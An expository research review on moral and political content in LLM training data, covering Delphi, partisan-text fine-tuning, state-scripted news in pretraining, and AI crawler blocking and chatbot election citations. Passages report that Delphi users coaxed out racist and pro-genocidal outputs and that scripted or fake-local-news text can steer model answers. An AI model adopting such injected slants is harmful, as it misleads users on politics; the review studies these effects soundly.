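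They collected about 130,000 retweets from the two weeks around the Brussels bombings of 22 March 2016 and searched them for words associated with each foundation. Words about care appeared in 9.0% of the tweets from suspicious accounts and 5.8% of those from trusted ones. The figures were 2.8% and 2.1% for harm, 3.1% and 1.7% for betrayal, 2.5% and 2.1% for loyalty, and 2.9% and 2.4% for authority. The use of fairness words did not differ significantly, and words about cheating were slightly more common in trusted news.

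The two groups contained equal numbers of tweets, so the gap in care words corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. That is larger than the reliability correlations for headlines, but still small. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers chose accounts. Propaganda accounts supplied 86% of the suspicious tweets, and the criteria for propaganda included trying to influence emotions and targeting audiences for political or religious purposes. Such accounts would be likely to moralize whether or not their stories were false. All the tweets date from the same two weeks, when a terrorist attack dominated the news.

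Because Volkova and colleagues studied retweets, their figures reflect what readers chose to pass on as well as what the accounts published. Moral content seems to affect what people share. The research summarized in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) indicates that moral-emotional language helps messages spread, that hostility toward an opposing group is especially effective at attracting engagement, and that people who rely more on emotion are worse at telling true news from false. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of YouTube in South Korea and the United States, cites a 2024 *Science* paper by McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues titled *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. *Less Is Moral* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Abdurahman and colleagues that links the sharing of misinformation to how well it targets an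 audience's moral values.

Nørregaard and colleagues, by contrast, collected articles from outlets' websites, including many articles that few people shared. Unreliable outlets may publish headlines that are only slightly more moralized than those of reliable outlets, while their most moralized stories are shared much more widely. In that case, the difference would be smaller in a language model's training text if that text came from news sites rather than social media. Researchers could now use *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, to compare the moral language of outlets with different reliability ratings on a larger scale.

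### Delphi and other uses of the rules

The headline study was a demonstration at the end of a paper about a dataset, Social Chemistry, and the dataset has had much more influence than the study. Its best-known use is in Delphi, a system that takes a description of an act and returns a moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million question-and-answer pairs called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry, whose judgments the researchers turned into questions and answers using templates. Another 144,000 came from a collection of stories that people had written starting from Social Chemistry's rules.

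Delphi handles some changes of context well. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version, reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels for 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But Delphi, unlike GPT-4, had been trained on judgments from the same dataset. Even the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given a few examples first. Part of Delphi's lead therefore comes from training on how these annotators answer.

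The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, users easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

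Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better training would not solve the underlying problem. At best, such a model reproduces the answers its annotators would have given in a poll at the time, and those annotators were overwhelmingly white and American. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that nobody reported who annotated some of Delphi's other training data. Talat and colleagues also rejected the claim that Delphi merely describes people's morals, arguing that a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do, whatever its designers intended.

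Delphi labeled cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible". In the 1993 study of harmless acts, Philadelphians' judgments of a similar story differed sharply by class. Social Chemistry could have recorded such a division, because workers could write opposing rules and mark a judgment as controversial. Delphi returns only one verdict, which doesn't show users that people disagree.

In 2021 Jiang and colleagues presented the system as predicting "people's ethical judgments". In 2025 they narrowed this to the judgments of US participants, mainly educated white crowdworkers, and wrote that they do not necessarily endorse those judgments. They also acknowledged that the system has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They now favour combining judgments learned from crowds with explicit principles that can correct shared prejudices, an idea they take from the philosopher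 John Rawls. This answers part of the criticism, but someone still has to choose the principles.

Other researchers have used Delphi to steer game-playing agents toward socially acceptable behaviour and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Researchers have also used Social Chemistry's verdicts as the correct answers when testing other models. In *TrustGPT* (2023), for example, the correct answer for "Not caring for Christmas" is "It's okay". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether a model's answers match human judgments of prepared scenarios. On a test built from Social Chemistry, a model could lose marks for answering as most people in Cairo or rural Alabama would, wherever those people disagree with a few Mechanical Turk workers.

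## Political content in training data and its effect on models

Most AI companies keep their models' training text secret, but a few developers publish it, and researchers have begun to count the political documents in it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training sets of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every set, but they did not measure moral foundations.

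### Counting left and right documents

Ceron and colleagues chose these three models because their training sets hardly overlap, so shared documents cannot explain any similarities. They drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining set and samples of 200,000 from most of the other sets, skipping collections of code and mathematics, then removed documents not in English. Each document had the same chance of selection, so a short blog post counts as much as a book, although a model learns from far more words in the book.

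Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions used the American meanings of left and right. The models had to consider a document's wording (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies it supported, and which aspects of an issue it left out. "Neutral" covered both nonpolitical documents and political ones that took no clear side. If one model chose neutral and the other chose a side, the document counted as taking that side.

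| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

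On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents took a political side. The post-training sets contain less political text, but it is more lopsided.

Part of that imbalance probably comes from teaching the assistant to avoid offensive or harmful answers. Common topics among the political documents in OLMo 3's example answers include stereotypes, discrimination and harmful requests. The classifier treats support for social justice as left-leaning, so it could label an answer as left-leaning because it declines to write a joke about an ethnic group, even though many conservatives would also decline.

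As a second check, Ceron and colleagues matched documents from the three pretraining sets that record web addresses to a list of 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents, but they also made up 79% of the list (74 of 94), so the result is weaker evidence of a left-leaning skew than it seems. The mix also depends on which outlets let AI companies collect their articles.

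### How classifier errors change the ratio

To test the classifier, the researchers ran it on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and mistook most of the rest for neutral. The true ratio of left to right should therefore be higher than the measured one. If we ignore other kinds of error, the correction is:

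true ratio = measured ratio × (share of right-leaning documents found ÷ share of left-leaning documents found)

Correcting the measured ratio here means multiplying it by 0.75 ÷ 0.59, or 1.27, which raises the range for the pretraining sets from 1.66–2.55 to about 2.1–3.2. The classifier did better on 145 documents from OLMo's own training data, finding 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Those figures reduce the correction to 1.10 and give a range of 1.8–2.8.

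False alarms are harder to correct for. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14% of neutral articles as left or right. Its false alarm rate on the training sets must be lower, because it labelled at most about 6% of those documents as political. But about 95% of the training documents are neutral, so even a low rate matters. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, nearly a third of its political documents would be false alarms. If these were split evenly between left and right, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.4 instead of 1.77. If they were all labelled left, right-leaning documents would actually slightly outnumber left-leaning ones.

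That last case is unlikely because the classifier's mistakes in the news test were fairly balanced, with about 140 articles wrongly labelled as left-leaning and 120 as right-leaning. The direction of the reported imbalance is therefore probably right. But the confidence intervals that Ceron and colleagues report, such as 1.73 to 1.82 for Dolma 3, cover only sampling error, so they make the ratios look far more precise than they are.

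### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues next asked whether models take the same positions as their training data. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. The score for each policy is:

score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. These are the results for RefinedWeb, the data for Falcon 2:

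| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
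| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The researchers scored the models using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is a proposal for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. The researchers put each statement to each model in 72 ways, including negated versions, and collected 30 answers to each version. A model that always supports a policy scores 1, and one that gives inconsistent answers scores close to 0.

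They then correlated the eight scores for each model with the eight scores for its training data. The average correlation over seven pairings was 0.88. Five pairings came from successive versions of OLMo 3, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia, which often failed to give a usable answer, had a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant.

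Eight points are very few for a correlation. The usual way to find the margin of error is to transform the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose error depends only on the number of points *n*:

z = artanh(r), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For Falcon 2, *z* is 1.38, with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.50 to 2.25, which corresponds to correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. The training data and the model's answers might therefore share between 21% and 96% of their variance.

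The choice of policies creates a bigger problem. The left usually supports the first four in the table, and the right usually supports the last four. Any two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others, which is enough to produce a high correlation. A model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's, even though it had learned nothing about which policies the documents favour most.

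The correlation also can't show that a model learned its positions from its own training data, because the pretraining sets are so alike. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match Pythia's training data almost as well as its own. The audit gives good evidence that the training sets and most of the models lean left on these issues. It gives much less evidence on whether models reproduce the finer pattern of opinion in their data, though law and order is one of the weaker stances in the data and the weakest in most of the models.

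### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) has more data points and also covers public opinion. It used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. In one case, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

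The researchers put the same questions to eight models. They also searched five large training sets for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". They then had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Llama's ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of 80 documents.

Two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study whose exact pretraining data was public, correlated with that data at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. Neither version correlated significantly with surveyed Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. Both were significantly closer to the training data than to any of these groups, and so was GPT-4o, whose own training data is unknown.

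Not every model fit this pattern. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with its own training sets. Llama 3 70B was also used to judge the documents. If its own opinions affected those judgments, its measured correlation with the training data would be too high, and perhaps the other models' would be too.

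Xu and colleagues' finding is still better evidence of a link than the eight policy scores, because it rests on four times as many data points and its questions were not designed to fall into two partisan blocks. It also fits the difference Frimer and others found between surveys and published writing, since a model that matches what people write online may not match any group of voters.

### Training models on partisan text

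Correlations cannot show that political text causes a model's leanings, so researchers have to change the text and see whether the model changes. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were already old and small at the time. They continued each model's pretraining on one of six similarly sized collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They first filtered out hateful posts to test the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

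They then gave the models the Political Compass test, whose 62 statements place people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift they highlight was in RoBERTa, which moved from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to −3.03 on the liberal side after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic one, and news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Training on more partisan text, or on the same text more times, did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

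The shifts also affected practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. In detecting hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. For hate speech against White people, the scores were 86.2 and 86.9. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient toward outlets such as CNN, while the right-leaning models did the opposite. These differences are mostly small and not entirely consistent. For example, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst at detecting hate speech against men.

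A more recent experiment shows that the effect can survive later training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received standard English-language post-training.

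After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web pages answered yes, the one trained on unscripted news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no. This design is stronger than Feng and colleagues' because the articles were matched, so differences in subject or language cannot explain the extra effect of the scripts.

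Waight and colleagues also found the scripted or state-selected material in CulturaX, a public training set of web text. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with that material. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the rest. Filtering by source would therefore miss most of it. Messing, one of the researchers, later tested newer commercial models and found that they complete memorized phrases from state media much more often than the models in the original study did.

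Partisan text can have an even wider effect when a model is trained on it last. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on think-tank articles. They trained one version on 147 articles by the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and another on 92 articles by two left-leaning organizations. The articles were dry and factually defensible. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the first version's answers moved right by an average of 0.07 and the second's moved left by 0.11.

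The right-leaning articles were about taxes and economic policy, but answers about the environment also moved, from 0.63 to 0.49. On questions designed to bring out extreme views, the share of strongly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning articles and to 5.1% with the left-leaning ones. The two sets differed in size and subject, with the left-leaning articles covering guns, immigration and the minimum wage, so these results do not show that conservative text is more radicalizing.

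These experiments show that political text can change a model's answers, including on subjects the text never mentions, but they don't measure how much OLMo 3's answers would change if its developers balanced Dolma 3. In the experiments, the model is trained on concentrated writing from one side after it has learned most of what it knows. In Dolma 3, left-leaning documents make up under 4% of the sample and are mixed in with right-leaning documents and far more neutral text. Measuring the effect of balancing them would require pretraining two models from scratch on different mixtures, which is very expensive.

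### Whether the lean comes from pretraining or post-training

OLMo 3 already took the same side on the eight issues before post-training, although its answers were less consistent. The correlation between its answers and the training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after it learned from example answers, and with only eight data points, that increase could be chance. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match. Xu and colleagues similarly found no significant correlation between their models' positions on court cases and the post-training data.

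There is a mathematical reason for a base model's leanings to persist. In preference training, the model learns to favour answers that earn a higher reward, a number meant to reflect what people prefer, while staying close to the base model. In the ideal case, the odds between two answers A and B become:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

Here β controls how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model is three times as likely to support a carbon tax as to oppose one. If both answers earn the same reward, the odds stay three to one no matter how long training lasts.

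This may explain a result in *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how models' values change during post-training. Widely used preference data hardly changed those values, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair expressed similar ones. Pairs with a clear contrast in values did change the model. Training it to imitate example answers had a much stronger effect than ordinary preference data, and the effect lasted through the later stages. OLMo 3's example answers are also the most lopsided of the six sets in the audit.

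The reward can carry a bias from pretraining. Developers usually compute it with a reward model, a language model retrained to score answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had the models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The underlying base models showed the same difference. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove.

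Post-training also changes a model's political leaning considerably. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found assistants lean further left than their base models. One possible cause is training models to prefer true statements, which has little to do with political text. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), reward models trained this way also tended to prefer left-leaning statements, and the writing style of the training examples did not explain most of the effect. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents may therefore miss part of what makes a model lean left.

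*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) questions whether an assistant's left lean is real. Tam gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base model took the side the opening suggested, or sometimes an unexpected one. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people" and that Donald Trump's presidency was "a disaster for the environment". The assistant described the policy or listed arguments on both sides. Tam argues that tests in which a model must agree or disagree rule out this balanced answer, and so may create a left lean that people would not see in normal use.

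This objection also applies to the audits, since both used questions that call for a choice between two sides. But an assistant that nearly always picks the left-wing option when it has to choose still has a political lean, and that matters to a user who asks which candidate or policy to support. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that more recent research confirms a leftward tendency but finds that earlier tests exaggerated its size.

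Pretraining seems to give a model the ability to write from either political side and a modest lean in its default answers. Training on example answers then has the most influence on which voice the assistant uses, and ordinary preference data mainly reinforces that voice. The evidence for this sequence is thin because OLMo 3 is the only model in the main audit whose training text is public at every stage.

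### Why policy positions are not moral foundations

None of these political measurements shows which moral foundations the training text appeals to. A stance classifier gives the same label to two articles that take the same position for different moral reasons. One article may support environmental protection because pollution makes children ill (care), and another because people have defiled God's creation (sanctity). Articles opposing immigration may likewise appeal to loyalty to the nation or to fairness for low-paid workers.

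The left-right imbalance probably has little effect on the amount of each kind of moral language in the training data. In Frimer's pooled studies, political leaning and the use of sanctity words correlated at 0.14, which amounts to a gap of 0.28 standard deviations between left and right groups of equal size. Left-leaning documents make up 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3. Compared with an even split, that share would lower the average use of sanctity words in political documents by about 0.04 standard deviations, and political documents are only 6% of the sample. Most of a model's moral language must come from the text that the audit calls neutral, which includes fiction, advice and family stories.

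No published study appears to have counted moral foundations across a whole pretraining set, although researchers could run a classifier such as Mformer on the same random samples. The closest evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, seven of them base models. They fed each model scenarios based on the Moral Foundations Vignettes and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activity for other acts from the average for acts that violate it, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lay further along the direction than posts about ordinary social norms.

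All seven base models separated all five foundations, so pretraining alone teaches models to tell the foundations apart. In some cases, the separation was only slightly better than guessing. Authority was the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least. Post-training changed the pattern differently in each family of models. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B.

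A model can distinguish a moral foundation clearly without giving it much weight. For example, a base model may recognize an appeal to loyalty and still continue a text that mocks it. Christian and colleagues came closer to measuring weight by checking how reward models ranked words from a moral foundations dictionary. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences went the same way when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so they may reflect how readily each model uses such words rather than what it values. The difference reversed only for care, as it should if it reflects a real preference.

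Yu and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. Shifting it along a foundation's direction raised the model's MFQ-2 score for that foundation, and shifting it the opposite way lowered the score. These shifts also changed the models' answers to a question about political ideology, with the binding foundations linked to conservatism, as they are in surveys of people.

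## Which news sites let AI crawlers in

AI companies gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. Many also use the archive of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose copies of web pages go back to 2008. Publishers can ask crawlers to stay out by putting two lines in a file called robots.txt on their site. One line names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the other lists the pages it should not visit, with a single slash standing for the whole site.

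Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file. Under the IETF's standard for these files, the *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Research cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. Other operators are less careful, and another test, cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), found that compliance varies with the type of bot.

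During the 2024 US election campaign, VOA reported that two-thirds of high-quality news sites were blocking AI models, according to the ratings company NewsGuard, and that AI therefore often has to learn from worse sources. Good evidence now supports the claim about blocking, but it is much harder to establish that AI learns from worse sources as a result.

### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

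The most detailed comparison comes from Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?* They took 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose disputed ratings the headline study also used, and checked each site's robots.txt for rules about 63 AI crawlers. They fetched the files from seven places around the world in case sites served different versions by region, but found no discernible difference.

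| | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Barred GPTBot, May 2025 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Barred Common Crawl's crawler, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Sites without the file allow all crawlers. When they are included, the shares of working sites that barred a crawler are slightly lower, at 58% and 7%.

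The gap is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% four months later and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. After reports in mid-2024 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable publishers changed their rules for its crawler from partial access to none.

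To count as reputable, a site needed a high factual rating and either a position near the political centre or a pro-science label. The comparison therefore left out accurate but strongly partisan outlets, so part of the gap between the two groups could reflect political moderation rather than accuracy.

Some sites go further and actively block AI crawlers by refusing to send them pages. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each homepage under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They then repeated the neutral request to exclude sites that had changed for other reasons. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites was much smaller for active blocking. Anthropic-AI was blocked by 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites, and ClaudeBot by 24.8% and 25.6%.

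Misinformation sites are less open to Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, than their robots.txt files suggest. About a quarter of them blocked it, though only 3% disallowed it in the file. Perhaps their owners leave blocking to a hosting or security company and never think about robots.txt.

Popularity might also explain the gap, since bigger sites have more staff and more to protect. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity rankings of the reputable and misinformation sites that blocked a crawler. The two groups looked similar within roughly the 10,000 most visited sites and diverged after that, which the researchers took as evidence that popularity alone does not explain the gap. This test is weak because it compares only the sites that block, and comparing blocking rates among equally popular sites would be better. The researchers also checked the most popular misinformation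 sites by hand, and 4 of the 14 they could reach blocked an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, but still well below the rate for reputable sites, so popularity probably explains some of the gap. Business model may matter too, because a newspaper that sells subscriptions loses something when a chatbot repeats its reporting, while a propagandist may welcome the audience. The researchers left the role of size and business model to future work.

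### Blocking by political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets, again using Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that politically neutral outlets were the most likely to block AI crawlers. GPTBot was blocked by 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

The difference between left and right disappeared when the researchers measured leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to a site on Twitter, using earlier data for about 15,200 websites of all kinds. Of the sites with mixed audiences, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with strongly Democratic audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly Republican ones. Partisan sites were more open than those in the middle by both measures, but whether the right is more open than the left depends on which sites a researcher counts and who rates them.

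A smaller American study, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), covered 153 outlets and 27 crawlers. It found that crawlers could access less than 40% of centre-left material but nearly 80% of far-right material. The figures deserve some caution because the firm's founder is a campaign strategist and the announcement calls for regulation. They fit the ratings-based result, but both studies relied on the same rater.

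### From blocked crawlers to training text

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training sets, and they say they cannot link a site's rules to its presence in one. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the gap's effect could be. Suppose reputable sites once supplied 90% of the words that Common Crawl collected from these two groups, and misinformation sites supplied 10%. If every site that now bars Common Crawl's crawler dropped out, and all sites were the same size, misinformation would make up about 17% of the new text. That is a substantial change, but it applies only to news pages collected from now on.

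When a publisher starts blocking crawlers, its pages remain in the copies that developers already hold. Common Crawl's archive contains more than 9.5 petabytes, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a public training set drawn from that archive, and found that more than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Old copies lack information about this year's election, but they are nearly as useful as new ones for teaching a model that people disapprove of lying.

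Developers also filter what they collect. To make FineWeb-Edu, a language model scored half a million passages from the larger FineWeb collection for educational quality, from 0 to 5. A simpler program extended the scoring to the rest, and only passages scoring at least 3 were kept. The share of FineWeb that would pass rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. It should have fallen if blocking were reducing the supply of good text. This is reassuring about textbooks and explanations, but less so about news, because the filter does not check facts and could pass a fluent article with an invented statistic.

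The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde are among the outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers but bar those of other companies, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Such an outlet would still count toward the 60.0% that bar AI crawlers. But PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good counted only about a dozen major public agreements, covering just over 50 publications, while 1,908 of the reputable sites in the main study barred at least one crawler. Licensing therefore helps large companies obtain text from large newspapers, but does little for local papers or for developers who cannot pay.

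The most direct evidence is Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's comparison of FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025. The share from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not say that blocking caused these changes, and their comparison starts three years before most of the blocking began. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because they do not define the totals behind these percentages and their discussion gives much larger increases since 2023, of 54.6% for strongly partisan sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right.

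Blocking also covered a small part of the training text when researchers last audited it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, cites figures for several widely used web collections. By April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered just over 5% of the text in these collections, up from almost nothing a year earlier, but more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The share has probably grown since. It is plausible that models learn about recent events from less reliable news, but nobody has measured the effect on a finished model.

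### Sources that chatbots find when they search

A chatbot can also look up pages while answering a question. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text and a separate program, ChatGPT-User, to fetch these pages. OpenAI states that because a user starts these visits, robots.txt rules "may not apply". Perplexity takes a similar view, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal. A newspaper can therefore be missing from a model's training text and still appear in its answers, or the reverse.

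AI models cite very different sources. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November midterms, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. The most cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. These outlets don't suggest that the models relied on misinformation.

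Chatbot answers about elections are easier to manipulate when a race gets little coverage. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes ten sites that posed as local newspapers, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT cited it when saying that he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in about half its answers. Nobody has established who runs them. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the way a company selects search results matters as well as what is on the web. The sites favoured Democrats, although the ratings-based studies found right-leaning outlets the most open to crawlers, so we can't infer the politics of what a chatbot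 cites from the politics of the outlets that block training.

A source can gain this kind of influence without being partisan. One man built the Ballot Brief, a small website, with AI agents and designed it partly for chatbots to read. In tests described in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), the site appeared in 22% of ChatGPT's election answers and 75% of Microsoft Copilot's.

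The broader audits differ on how bad the problem is, partly because they count different things. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, 90% of chatbot answers about the midterms had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which means much of the 90% depends on judgments about slant and sourcing. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, though they mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. The comparison is useful because many people who stop asking a chatbot will go back to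 a search engine.

### What a change of sources could do to a model's norms

Searching does not change the model's internal numbers, so a partisan page can distort one answer without affecting the norms the model has learned. Those norms could be affected if the company later trains on its users' conversations, which may contain text from the pages the chatbot fetched.

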